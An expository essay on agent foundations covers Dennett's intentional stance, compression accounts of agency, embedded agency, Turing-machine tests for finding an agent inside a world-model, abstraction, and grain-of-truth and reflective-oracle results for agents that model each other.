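# Modelling one agent inside another, and agents as short descriptions of preferences

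## What an agent, a preference ordering and a short description are

Agent foundations is a field between philosophy, mathematics and computer science that studies what it means for a system to have goals and beliefs and to act on them. For example, a driver at a junction sees an oncoming car slow down with its indicator flashing and thinks that its driver wants to turn left. From this he predicts that she will wait for a gap, cut across and leave by the side road. He knows nothing about her neurons or her steering linkage, and his prediction would be the same if either were different.

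This scene raises two questions. How can one mind hold a model of another that is about as complicated as itself and may be modelling it at the same moment? And why do five words about a goal let us predict so much? On the second question, some theorists suspect that calling something an agent is the same as giving a short description of regularities in what it prefers or does.

### The basic terms

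An agent is a system that someone describes as choosing actions because of what it wants and believes. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, after every possible history. For example, a driver's policy might be to brake whenever the car ahead has braked and otherwise hold speed. A world-model is the representation an agent uses to predict what will happen, including what other agents will do. The driver's world-model might include the expectation that the oncoming car will cut across.

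A preference ordering ranks outcomes from worse to better without specifying how much better. For example, a driver might rank a crash below arriving late, and arriving late below arriving on time. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. For this driver, 0, 1 and 2 would work, and so would 0, 9 and 10. These two assignments imply different preferences only over gambles. A coin toss between a crash and arriving on time averages 1 under the first assignment, the same as arriving late, but 5 under the second, well below the 9 for arriving late. A utility function that also reproduces preferences between gambles therefore carries more information than the ordering.

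The description length of an object is the number of bits in its shortest description in a fixed language. A thousand digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a short description ("write 01 five hundred times"), while a record of a thousand coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than the record itself.

The words "in a fixed language" matter. Take two general-purpose programming languages, A and B. Any description in B becomes a description in A once one puts an interpreter for B, written in A, in front of it. Writing $K$ for description length and $c$ for the length of the interpreter, this gives

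$$K_A(x) \le K_B(x) + c$$

for every object $x$, with the same $c$ throughout. If the description of $x$ runs to a billion bits, an interpreter of a few thousand makes no practical difference. If $x$ is the switching rule of a thermostat, which fits in a few dozen bits, the choice of language can settle the whole comparison.

### The intentional stance

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) distinguished three ways of predicting a chess computer. The physical stance uses the state of the hardware and the laws of nature, which would work in principle but is hopeless in practice. The design stance uses the program and assumes that nothing breaks, but Dennett thought the best machines of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way. The intentional stance predicts a system by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. An opponent can still work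 out which move would be most rational, given the goal of checkmate and the information the computer has, and expect that move. Dennett left aside whether the computer really has beliefs, since the calculation is the same whether or not we call them that.

A decade later, Dennett (1981) set out the procedure in *True Believers*. The predictor treats an object as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, then what it ought to want, and predicts that it will further those wants in the light of those beliefs. Dennett himself raised the obvious objection. If we credit the lectern in the room with the belief that it stands at the centre of the civilised world, and with a desire to remain there, the intentional stance predicts its behaviour perfectly. He answered that nobody gains any predictive power from this, because we already knew that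 the lectern would stay put and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, wanted a stricter rule. He held that attributing goals to a system is legitimate only when it unifies episodes that otherwise have little in common. This rule would exclude thermostats, which Dennett was willing to include as a degenerate case.

Dennett imagined a contest that shows why goal descriptions can be so short. It is between an Earthling and a Martian who can compute the motion of every particle. Both overhear Mrs Gardner talking on the telephone to someone who is coming home within the hour, bringing the boss to dinner and picking up wine on the way. The Earthling predicts that a car will soon stop on the drive and two people will get out with a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after computing a vast number of interactions,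 including a slowdown at an intersection five miles away that averts a collision. The Earthling could ignore the intersection because the driver would have adjusted to different traffic and still arrived. A goal description specifies the end point that many different paths share, so it saves the bits needed to specify the path.

### Real patterns

That saving is measurable, and Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, used it to argue about whether beliefs exist. He printed six frames, each of ten rows of ninety dots, using a program that alternates ten black dots with ten white ones and then adds random noise, from 1 per cent in the cleanest frame to 50 per cent in the noisiest. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. A nearly clean frame can be sent in a shorter message that gives the rule and then lists the exceptions ("dots 57, 88, ..."). Dennett took from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin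 the definition of a random series as one with no description appreciably shorter than itself. It led to his own criterion that a pattern in some data is real if there is a description of the data more efficient than the dot-by-dot copy, whether or not anyone can come up with it.

The saving shrinks as the noise increases. Picking out one dot among 900 takes 10 bits, so with 1 per cent of the dots flipped, listing the nine exceptions takes 90 bits. At 25 per cent noise, the list has 225 entries and takes 2,250 bits, far more than the plain copy. Better codes exist, though, and by Claude Shannon's formula for the information in random events, the exceptions need at least about 730 bits. The pattern therefore still passes the test, but not by much. At 50 per cent noise, the exceptions need the full 900 bits, so nothing is saved. The website Geometry Matters reproduces a similar demonstration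 by Tyler Millhouse with image files, in which six pictures of 65 KB each, with increasing noise, compress to 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 KB.

Dennett argued that a description language has to cover every possible frame, and that a naming system for all of them needs 900 bits in the worst case. This rules out the crudest tricks, such as agreeing beforehand that the letter F stands for the sixth frame and sending only the letter. It does not remove the constant $c$, since two fully general languages can still give shorter descriptions to different small objects.

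How short a description can be also depends on whether it must reproduce the exact dots. "Alternating bars with 25 per cent noise" is a very short description of a family of frames. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*, a review of Dennett's essays, points out that randomness is easy to compress when the aim is to reproduce the statistics of a source instead of one particular signal. Most statements about goals are similarly loose. For example, "She wants to turn left" doesn't specify exactly when the car will move.

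Dennett applied the argument to agents using the Game of Life, a grid of cells in which one simple rule determines whether each cell is on or off at the next step. A configuration of about $10^{13}$ cells can contain a general-purpose computer that plays chess. To predict its next move, one can calculate a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps, or one can work out white's best move. The second method is a shortcut, but its prediction may be wrong because the program may play badly or stray debris may hit the machine mid-game.

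He also accepted that, on his view, two observers may interpret the same person through different sets of beliefs and desires, each predict well over the long run, and still disagree on some crucial case, with no deeper fact to settle which is right. Many realists would resist this. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), a mathematical treatment of the stance, likewise allows that there are in general many ways to interpret one system as an agent, so a short description in terms of goals need not be the only one.

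### The compression view

The compression view applies Dennett's criterion to agents. On this view, a system is an agent to the extent that a description in terms of goals is shorter, or predicts better for its length, than the alternatives. *Discovering Agents* (2022) credits a version of this view to *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which presents a statistical test that compares describing a system by its goals with describing it by its input-output rule.

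Better predictions allow shorter descriptions, because an efficient code uses $\log_2(1/p)$ bits for an event that the predictor gave probability $p$. Dennett estimated that in chess the intentional stance usually eliminates only about ninety per cent of the legal moves, but that still reduces the bits needed to name one of forty legal moves from about 5.3 to 2. Over forty moves this saves roughly 130 bits. The description must also state, once, the goal and the procedure that turns it into moves. For a good chess program, the bits saved exceed this added length after enough games. For the lectern they never do, because "stays put" is shorter than any description that attributes desires to it.

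This claim could turn out to be false. Testing it requires first settling what the description describes, and there are at least three candidates.

- A preference ordering. Singling out one ranking of 100 outcomes takes about 525 bits in general. "More money is better" takes far fewer, however many outcomes there are, and an ordering picked at random almost certainly has no such summary.
- A policy. After twenty yes-or-no observations there are about a million possible histories, so a table that gives one of two actions for each needs about a million bits. A goal, together with a method for pursuing it, may replace the table.
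- A physical system. In the Game of Life example this is the whole array of cells, and the goal description throws nearly all of it away in order to keep the chess moves.

Success with one of these does not guarantee success with another. A weak chess player can have very simple preferences (a win over a draw, a draw over a loss) and a policy with so many blunders that the preferences hardly help to predict it. The lectern's policy has a trivially short description that doesn't mention preferences.

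The distinction also affects how strong the known objections are. *Discovering Agents* raises two. The first is that if an agent decides a single binary variable, its policy is already so short that no description in terms of goals can compress it. A defender could answer that such a thing is barely an agent, but that looks more like accepting the consequence than answering the objection. The second is that compression depends only on what a system actually does, when what it would do in other circumstances seems to matter too. This is a serious objection to compressing a record of observed behaviour, but a much weaker one to compressing a policy, which by definition covers the histories that never happen.

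*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) offers a rival account in which brevity plays no role. It starts from a physical system and gives conditions under which the system's dynamics are consistent with the beliefs and goals of a rational agent. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a decision problem in which the agent only partly observes the true state. An interpretation consists of a map from the system's internal states to probabilities over the problem's hidden states, and a model of how those hidden states change and produce the system's inputs. The system counts as solving the problem if its internal states change consistently with the map and the model, and its actions fit the goal, even if the interpretation predicts its behaviour no better than the physics does.

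### Why an agent inside its world is hard to model

Unlike Dennett's Martian, the driver is not watching from outside and has no computing power to spare. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrates the difference with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he can hold entirely in his mind and treat as a function from button presses to pictures. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy is an embedded agent, part of the world she is trying to change and made of the same material.

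The standard mathematical model of Alexei is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent. AIXI weights every computable environment by $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length in bits of the program that generates it, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. AIXI is uncomputable, so none of the environments it considers can contain it.

Emmy's first problem is that she is smaller than her world, so she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. Ordinary Bayesian learning starts with a collection of complete possible worlds and discards those that the evidence contradicts. This assumes that the collection includes the correct world. If it does not, a learner who gives a hypothesis prior probability $\pi$ is still guaranteed never to fall behind that hypothesis in predictive score by more than $\log(1/\pi)$. But her probabilities may be badly calibrated and her beliefs may oscillate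 forever. The existing proofs that AIXI acts well also all assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses.

Emmy is also part of what she has to model. A self-model complete in every detail would be as big as she is, or, as MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* puts it, "An agent can't fit inside its own head." However, Demski and Garrabrant allow that a small agent might know the exact laws of physics and the starting conditions. It would then have a correct description of everything, including itself, but could work out the consequences only very roughly. Description length doesn't include the time needed to work out those consequences, and for a bounded agent that time may be the larger problem.

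Emmy's world can also contain other agents as large as she is, including copies of her. If two such agents each predict the other by running the other's computation, neither ever finishes. Even with unlimited time, there is a risk of paradox. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to mapping an unfinished road when the builders will read the map and deliberately build a different route. Two rock-paper-scissors players who could each predict the other better than chance would face the same problem. In game theory, the solution is for both to play each move with probability one third, but this assumes the players are given that solution. Ideally, the priors of players who have to learn about each other would contain a grain of truth, meaning that each player's prior gives positive probability to what the others actually do. Such priors are hard to construct, and the general solution that Demski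 and Garrabrant cite, reflective oracles, requires unlimited processing power.

Emmy can hold only a high-level model, made of tables and chairs rather than atoms. "She wants to turn left" is such a model, and it leaves out most details about the other driver. Demski and Garrabrant note that standard probabilistic reasoning doesn't give a very good account of how to move between such a model and a more detailed one, or of how to tell a harmless mismatch between them from a sign that one needs revising. The driver at the junction faces this problem as soon as the oncoming car hits a patch of ice.

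## Finding an agent inside a world-model

The driver at the junction can plan only if he knows which part of his world-model represents him. To work out what would happen if he braked, he has to change the part that represents his foot and see how the rest of the model responds. A list of every atom at the junction would include those in his foot, but it wouldn't show which atoms were his. So planning first requires a way to tell, from descriptions of an agent and a world, whether the world contains the agent and, if so, where.

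One approach is exact and compares the two descriptions as programs. The other is approximate and discards most information about the agent, keeping only what affects things outside the agent.

### Agents and worlds as Turing machines

A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer. It has a tape divided into cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, a head that sits over one cell, and a finite number of internal states. At each step, the current state and the digit under the head determine which digit the machine writes, whether the head moves left, moves right or stays put, and which state comes next. A diagram can show the whole machine, with a circle for each state and an arrow for each possible step, labelled with the digit read, the digit written and the move.

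Any program can be written in this form, so we can write an agent that computes its actions as one such machine, $A$, and a world-model that computes predictions as another, $M$. We can then ask whether $M$ contains $A$ by comparing their diagrams.

The agent in this example is a tiny machine that copies the digit in the first cell into the cell on its right, then goes back to the first cell and halts. It needs four states. In *start* it leaves the first digit as it is and moves right, entering *carry-0* if the digit was 0 and *carry-1* if it was 1. In either carrying state it writes the digit it is carrying, moves left and enters *halt*. The machine is small enough to check by hand, though people wouldn't ordinarily call it an agent.

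A definition of containment should treat the agent as part of the world. The agent can be destroyed, so a model in which it drops an anvil on its own head should show it ceasing to work. AIXI cannot represent this, because its definition assumes that its inputs and outputs will continue. The world also keeps running while the agent thinks, and can interrupt it halfway through a computation. It should be possible to find the agent in a reasonable time, and the result should depend on what the agent computes, not on how its program is written.

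### An exact replica

The strictest definition is a simulation embedding. This is a set $R$ of pairs, each consisting of a state of $A$ and a state of $M$. The agent's starting state must have a partner in $M$, and partners must take matching steps. If $(p,q)$ is in $R$ and $A$ has an arrow from $p$ to $p'$ with label $\alpha$, then $M$ must have an arrow with the same label from $q$ to a partner of $p'$:

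$$p \xrightarrow{\alpha} p' \;\Rightarrow\; \exists q' :\; q \xrightarrow{\alpha} q' \text{ and } (p',q') \in R$$

For the copying machine, this means that once $M$ enters the partner of *start* with its head over the first cell, it must make the copy in exactly two steps. $M$ can do anything before that, and anything after it reaches the partner of *halt*. A programmer would say that $M$ calls $A$ as a subroutine.

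The definition allows for the agent's destruction, because one world might call the copying machine endlessly while another calls it only once. But it fails on the other two counts. While the agent reads the digit and writes it, nothing else happens in the world, and nothing can stop the agent between the two steps. During the call, the agent is as separate from its world as Alexei is from his video game.

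The test takes little computation, however. It starts with every pair of one agent state and one world state, then repeatedly removes pairs that break the rule until none do. With four agent states and a million world states, it starts with four million pairs, and the work grows only polynomially with the size of the two diagrams.

### Letting the world carry on

A weak simulation embedding loosens the rule. After $M$ has matched one of the agent's steps, it may follow any path through its own diagram before it arrives at the partner of the agent's next state. Writing $\rightsquigarrow$ for "there is a path to", the condition becomes

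$$p \xrightarrow{\alpha} p' \;\Rightarrow\; \exists q', q'' :\; q \xrightarrow{\alpha} q' \rightsquigarrow q'' \text{ and } (p',q'') \in R$$

$M$ can now read the first digit, move right, shift a cloud on a distant part of the tape, and come back to write the copy. One of the cells it passes might record whether an anvil has fallen. If one has, $M$ could take a branch with no path back, and the copy would never appear. The embedding would still hold, because the definition requires only that some path lead back. The definition therefore allows the agent to run alongside the world, be interrupted and be destroyed. The striking-out method also still works, but it first requires working out which states of $M$ can reach which others.

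The definition is far too broad, because $M$ may never take a path that appears in the diagram. Consider a world that cycles through three states, X, Y and Z, in that order. In X it moves right without changing the digit, in Y it writes 0 and moves left, and in Z it writes 1 and moves left. Make X the partner of *start*, Y of *carry-0*, Z of *carry-1*, and any of them the partner of *halt*. Each state of this world eventually leads to every other, so every arrow of the copying machine has a match. But if the first cell holds a 1, the world moves right, writes a 0 in the next cell and never changes it, so it fails to copy the 1 even though it contains the copying machine under this definition.

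The same problem arises with larger agents. A state has six possible instructions for reading a 0 (a choice of two digits to write and three moves) and six for reading a 1, so there are only 36 kinds of state. A world with one state of each kind, joined in a ring, weakly embeds every Turing machine.

A stricter definition would require $M$ actually to take the path back, and to leave the agent's part of the tape undisturbed meanwhile. The efficient test would then be lost, because no general method can determine whether a Turing machine will ever reach a given state. It is also unclear whether the definition should require an undisturbed tape. In *Space Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) developed a framework in which agents share their storage with the environment and the environment performs all of their computations, so having their memory overwritten is an ordinary risk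 for them.

### Programs that behave alike

Both definitions also miss agents that do the same thing in a different way. A programmer could write a copying machine that clears the second cell, then checks the first, and writes a 1 in the second only if the first holds a 1. The outcome is identical, but the arrows don't match. The obvious fix is to say that $M$ contains $A$ if it contains any machine $A'$ that computes the same function.

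This makes the question uncomputable. Suppose we want to know whether a program $T$ ever finishes. We can build a machine that takes a number $n$, runs $T$ for $n$ steps, and outputs 1 if $T$ has finished by then and 0 if it hasn't. This machine always halts, and $T$ runs forever exactly when the machine computes the same function as one that always outputs 0. A general test for equal behaviour would therefore solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no program can do. Without such a test, there is no general way to confirm that a candidate $A'$ is a legitimate stand-in for the agent.

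With short inputs and a time limit, one can compare all the cases. Inputs of twenty binary digits require about a million comparisons, and each further digit doubles the number. A bounded agent can reduce the work by merging models that predict the same behaviour, but its answer will then not be exact.

### The monks' treehouse

A more general difficulty with exact definitions is that they depend on what the machine would do if its tape held something else. For example, the partner of *start* must have the right arrow for a 0 even if the cell holds a 1.

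*When does one program simulate another?* describes monks who live in a huge treehouse and devote themselves to calculating a program $P$. Their computer is a sort of abacus with stone weights so heavy that moving one can bring the treehouse down. To prevent this, the monks run a second program on the other side of the house, and they have proved that the two sets of weights will always balance. It seems clear that the monks are running $P$. But if we test this by changing one digit, which means moving one stone, the treehouse collapses and the stones no longer match $P$.

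The test could allow a prop that holds up the tree, but a definition that lenient might also count an empty patch of air as running $P$, as long as a computer appears from nowhere whenever someone asks what would happen if a digit were different. The post assumes that the monks are computing $P$ and the air is not, but offers no definition that separates them.

The monks also check one another's work. If a stone is out of place, they put it back. If someone changes a monk's beliefs to fit the stone's new position, he finds contradictions in his mathematics, loses faith and gives up. A consistent change would have to alter every calculation of that stone's position at once. The post concludes that finding one copy of a program may require finding almost all the copies that interact with it. An agent may therefore be unable to locate itself first and look for its copies afterwards.

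The 36-state ring illustrates the opposite failure. Philosophers of mind have long worried that a sufficiently rich physical object can be mapped onto any program, which would make "this object runs that program" an empty claim. The ring is rich enough to have this problem, even though it is very small.

### Keeping what matters far away

In *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*, John Wentworth (2019) argued that the problems of embedded agency mostly reduce to problems of abstraction. He used "abstraction" to mean throwing away information while keeping the ability to predict some things reliably. For example, a physicist can discard the positions of the particles in a gas, keep their number and average energy, and still predict the pressure very precisely. Similarly, someone who tells a friend he is going to play tennis leaves out the racket, the opponent and all the atoms involved, but the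 friend can still predict a good deal about his afternoon.

On this approach, every map comes with a set of questions it can be used to answer. A street map of New York shows the distance from Times Square to the Met, but not where the potholes are. Wentworth added that an agent can plan with a map only if the map represents causes and changes to the map correspond to changes in the world. The agent also has to know which parts of the map its own computations control. It therefore still has to recognise itself, but it no longer needs a state-by-state replica to do so.

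What makes a summary a good one? Wentworth's *Motivating Abstraction-First Decision Theory* gives the condition that it should contain all the information about a thing that is relevant far away. Astronomers treat a distant star as a point with a mass, a position and a momentum, because the churning of its plasma usually makes no difference from here. In terms of probability, let $L_1$ and $L_2$ be the low-level details of two stars and $H_1$ and $H_2$ their summaries. The abstraction is valid if the details are independent once the summaries are known:

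$$P(L_1, L_2 \mid H_1, H_2) = P(L_1 \mid H_1)\, P(L_2 \mid H_2)$$

An astronomer with detailed data on one star can work out its mass and motion, use those to predict the mass and motion of the second star, and then revise her expectations about the second star's interior. If the abstraction is valid, this method gives the same answer as inferring one interior directly from the other. The abstraction fails if her forecast of one star's flares should depend on the other star's flares.

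This is a different standard from compression. Wentworth remarked that measures of compression or predictive power are a poor fit for abstraction, because they give higher scores for using all the available information. A subway map by design omits information that would help with prediction, but it is still correct in an important sense. If he is right, a description of someone in terms of her goals could be valid even if a somewhat longer one would predict her much better.

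### Two copies of one program

Describing running code as an agent is an abstraction. It discards the loops, arithmetic and data structures, and keeps only a statement of the form "this output maximises that objective, given this input". If the same program runs on two computers, describing each copy as an agent looks fine separately, but the two descriptions together violate the condition.

To see why, suppose that eight different programs would produce the same behaviour, and that an observer who knows only the behaviour considers them equally likely. If the two agents are unrelated, there are 64 equally likely combinations, and an observer who reads one agent's code learns nothing about the other's. If they are copies, only eight combinations are possible. Each has probability 1/8, but the formula for a valid abstraction requires 1/64. An observer who reads one copy's code learns all three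 missing bits about the other's. Moving the computers further apart makes no difference, because the correlation comes from the agents' shared origin. Wentworth compared this to two organisms of the same species, where the genome of one carries information about the genome of the other.

Wentworth's remedy was to draw the boundary around both copies and their source code and describe the whole as one agent, so that the correlated details are all inside the boundary. This resembles the advice of functional decision theory, a theory of rational choice under which each copy should act as if it were choosing for both. Wentworth reached his remedy by asking which descriptions are valid rather than what a rational agent ought to do. The boundary alone isn't sufficient, though, since drawing it around copies of an arbitrary script doesn't make them a maximiser. The condition also suggests why an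 agent might sometimes randomise its actions, since this could make its details independent of its copy's.

Wentworth acknowledged gaps in this argument. The largest is that the correlated details may not matter, because what happens depends on the two programs' outputs, and in the example all eight programs give the same outputs. He tentatively answered that an agent can't treat its own output as already known without paradox, so the internal match between the two programs is evidence that their outputs will match. He called this answer hand-wavy and said he wasn't satisfied with it.

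The answer seems better than he allowed, at least for bounded agents. The details left out of a summary would add nothing if it included the other agent's complete policy, but a bounded agent's summary is nearly always vaguer than that. For example, a driver may know that another driver wants to turn left but not what she will do if a cyclist appears. If she were his exact copy, he could find out a lot by asking what he would do himself, and "she wants to turn left" doesn't include that information.

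The other gap concerns agents that develop the same behaviour separately, as unrelated species sometimes do. Their outputs match but their internal details are independent, so the condition gives no reason to put them in one box. Here Wentworth deferred to Abram Demski, who had argued that decision theory should deal with behaviour that is correlated for a reason, and not necessarily with two agents that happen to have the same code.

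One commenter pointed out that a calculation of the sun's path would still work if two distant stars happened to be identical. Wentworth replied that an abstraction may still answer one question correctly when it fails on others, but it has to work for a whole class of questions. Besides, the abstraction breaks when there is a systematic correlation, given what the observer already knows, and not when there is a mere coincidence, such as two independent dice showing the same number.

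Another commenter thought that Wentworth couldn't avoid logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has. People describe one another as agents even when they know low-level facts that contradict the description. One can picture the truth as the model plus a list of corrections, with a longer list for a model that discards more. Wentworth answered that most everyday abstractions aren't like this. Someone who hears that there is a tree over there never had the details of its branches. An abstraction is also meant to answer only certain questions, and on those it doesn't contradict the low-level facts. This answer fits trees and gases, but the commenter's argument is stronger for two copies of a program. Wentworth's own example assumes that both agents know the whole set-up, so they already have the details but lack the time to work out what follows from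 them.

### Where an agent stops, and for how long it lasts

Wentworth pictured the simplest embedded agent as a finite piece of an enormous circuit. Information goes in, the piece calculates for a while, and one decision comes out. A commenter on *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* had trouble applying this picture to himself. He wasn't sure that his knee reflex was part of him as an agent, and his bedroom, which he had arranged so that people in it would read more and get fresh air, felt more like his own optimising than his startle at a loud noise did. Wentworth accepted that the boundary is flexible. On the input side, the agent can begin at the eye or at the optic nerve. The criterion is sharper on the output side, where the agent includes whatever it assumes it controls when it plans, so a driver's car is part of him while he is driving it.

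Another commenter argued that a theory of agents should describe learning over time. A bounded agent may not yet have learned how to respond to a situation, so we can expect it to improve but not to get any single decision right. Wentworth agreed that such a theory is needed eventually but thought it should come second, since people could see that cats pursue goals, and could work out some of those goals, long before anyone knew about the evolutionary process that produced cats. The commenter replied that cats learn too, and that theories of single decisions have already had most of the attention. They didn't settle the disagreement, which affects the search for agents because, if agency consists in improvement, an observer can't identify it from one decision and has to follow the system for some time.

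The same commenter doubted that a theory of ordinary maps would extend to maps that influence what they depict. Google's traffic map is an example, since drivers who follow its advice fill up the roads it recommends. Wentworth suggested that such a map could choose at random among several routes to recommend, and he expected the rules for doing so to follow from the simpler theory. The commenter suspected that the randomness a predictor needs when its prediction affects the outcome might be fundamentally different from ordinary ignorance. Wentworth thought this pointed at the right problem, but was more confident than the commenter that the solution would still look like probability.

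### What each answer costs

Writing down an exact world-model that includes oneself is easier than it sounds. *A Self-Embedded Probabilistic Model* points out that a program can represent an infinite sequence in finite space by computing each term only when needed. A world-model can work the same way, and can even represent a world that contains the model. But the model is hard to use, because some questions have no computable answer and others take longer to answer than the agent has before it must act. The agent can't store everything in advance either, given MIRI's point about the size of a full self-model, and the rest of the world may be larger still. Lewandowski and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! a Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, proved that an automaton embedded in its world is equivalent to an agent facing a partly observable decision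 problem with infinitely many states.

The exact tests therefore suit an outside observer who has both programs and plenty of time. Even then, the fast test that lets the world continue gives false positives, and the test that recognises different programs with the same behaviour can't be run in general.

A summary takes much less computation to use once the agent has it, but Wentworth offered no algorithm for finding the agents in a world-model. He thought the hardest part would be recognising the processes inside the world that make maps of their own. A commenter pointed to a similar problem in games with hidden information, such as poker. Researchers there look for the smallest simplified game that preserves a given accuracy, and have typically found that getting close to the best simplification takes at least as much computation as solving the full game. The commenter expected the same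 of abstractions in general, in which case a bounded agent would have to settle for summaries that are good enough. Wentworth replied that this sounded relevant and that he would look into it.

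## Two agents that each model the other

In matching pennies, two players each put down a coin at the same moment, heads up or tails up. The matcher wins if the coins match, and the mismatcher wins if they differ. Suppose both follow deterministic policies and each predicts the other correctly. If the matcher expects heads, she plays heads. The mismatcher foresees this and plays tails, so the matcher's prediction was wrong. Starting from tails leads to the same contradiction. The game has only four outcomes, and in each the loser would have won by turning over their own coin.

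The contradiction comes from the rules of the game, so more computing power would not help, but randomising does. If both players toss their coins, each can correctly predict the other's policy (even odds) but not how the coin will land, and neither can do better by changing policy alone. That makes this pair of policies a Nash equilibrium, the only one in matching pennies. But it doesn't explain how two players who start out ignorant of each other's policies could learn to play this way.

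### A grain of truth

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) gave a condition under which they do learn it. The players repeat the same game forever. Each knows her own payoffs, values later payoffs less than earlier ones, sees every move, and starts with a prior over the policies the others might be following. She updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule after each round and always plays a best response, a policy with the highest expected payoff given those beliefs.

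Kalai and Lehrer proved that if the players' priors contain a grain of truth, the players will eventually predict the future of the game accurately, and their play will come arbitrarily close to an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing policy. A grain of truth means that each player's prior assigns some positive probability, however small, to the others' actual policies.

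The result about prediction follows from how Bayesian averaging works. Suppose a player gives the true policy a prior weight $w$. Her probability for any sequence of moves is a weighted average over all the policies she considers, so it cannot be less than the true policy's share of that average:

$$\xi(x) \ge w\,\mu(x)$$

Here $\xi(x)$ is the probability she gives to the sequence $x$, and $\mu(x)$ is its true probability. Taking logarithms gives the usual limit of $\log_2(1/w)$ bits on how far she can fall behind, or about ten bits if $w$ is one in a thousand. A theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins (1962) then guarantees that her predictions of the entire future sequence converge to the true probabilities. Once all the players predict correctly and play best responses to their predictions, they are playing best responses to one another.

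*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example that meets the condition. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose each player considers only policies of the form "cooperate until round $t$ or until the other defects, then defect forever", with one policy for every $t$ and one that never defects first. The best response is to cooperate until the other seems likely enough to defect soon, then defect forever. This response is one of the policies considered, so both players have a grain of truth, and they end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

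The example depends on which strategies are on the list. If we add tit for tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer on the list.

### Why the condition is hard to meet

Adding the missing policy doesn't solve the problem, as Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Suppose Ann's best response is missing from Bob's list, and we add it. This changes Bob's beliefs, so his best response may change to a policy that is missing from Ann's list. Adding that policy changes Ann's beliefs, and so on. The process ends only if the lists are already rich enough to contain the best responses to themselves.

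Longer lists bring a further difficulty because a Bayesian player has to average over every hypothesis in her prior and then plan against the average, which usually takes more computation than any single hypothesis on the list. AIXI is the extreme case because it is uncomputable, so two AIXI agents that play each other are outside each other's priors.

Natural priors fail even in matching pennies. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, illustrate this with a point that the economist John Nachbar had made against Kalai and Lehrer. The players care only about the current round, don't know each other's payoffs, and each believe that the other is tossing a coin of unknown but fixed bias. After a few rounds, heads and tails will almost certainly have slightly different expected payoffs, so each player chooses the better one for certain.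 Both play heads for certain in some rounds and tails for certain in others. No coin of fixed bias behaves like that, so neither player's prior includes the other's actual strategy.

Nachbar turned this tension into a theorem. As Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, summarise his results, no class of policies for games like matching pennies can have all of these properties:

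- Each player learns to predict the other's moves.
- The class is closed under simple changes to a policy, such as swapping heads and tails.
- For every randomised policy in the class, there is a deterministic one that only ever makes moves to which the randomised policy gives more than some fixed probability.
- Each player always has a policy in the class that is close to a best response.

Foster and Young's own theorem makes no assumption about priors at all. In their version of matching pennies, the prizes are an ice cream cone, a milk shake, a coke and a bag of chips, and neither player knows how much the other likes each of them. Suppose that the history so far leads player B to expect heads from player A with probability 0.127. B will randomise only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected utility for her:

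$$0.127\,u(\text{buy cone}) + 0.873\,u(\text{eat chips}) = 0.127\,u(\text{drink coke}) + 0.873\,u(\text{buy shake})$$

Only finitely many histories are possible by any given round, so B could have arrived at only finitely many predictions. If nature drew her utilities from a continuous range before the game began, the probability that they satisfy this equation for any of those predictions is zero. The same is true of A. So each player chooses either heads or tails with certainty, and they cannot both be predicting well.

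This argument assumes players look only one round ahead, but Foster and Young extended the result to players who plan further. In the published version of *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, they conclude that predictions are badly wrong a positive fraction of the time, whereas in a preprint they had claimed that this happens in almost every round. They also noted that an outside observer might notice nothing wrong, because the long-run frequencies of heads and tails can still settle at their equilibrium values.

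### An oracle for programs that use it

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) pointed out in *Reflective Oracles* that any general method of predicting programs would run into a version of the liar's paradox, because one could write a program that predicts its own output and then returns the opposite. They solved this with a special kind of oracle. In computability theory, an oracle is a black box that programs can query, and it may give answers that no program could compute.

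The programs here are probabilistic Turing machines, which can toss coins as well as query the oracle. A query consists of a machine $T$, an input $x$ and a number $p$, and it amounts to the question "Does $T$ output 1 on input $x$ with probability greater than $p$?" The oracle $O$ returns 1 for yes and 0 for no. It is reflective if the following holds for every query, including queries about machines that use $O$ themselves:

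$$P(T(x)=1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p)=1$$
$$P(T(x)=0) > 1-p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p)=0$$

If $T$ outputs 1 with probability exactly $p$, neither line applies, and the oracle may return 0, 1, or a random choice between them. It has similar freedom if $T$ sometimes runs forever, because it can assign the probability that $T$ never halts to either output.

The oracle needs this freedom to handle a machine that queries whether it is more likely than not to output 1, and then outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer. If the oracle always returned 1, the machine would always output 0, so the oracle's answer would violate its rule. Always returning 0 fails in the same way. But if the oracle returns each answer half the time, the machine outputs 1 with probability one half. This is the threshold in the query, so the rule allows any answer, including a random one.

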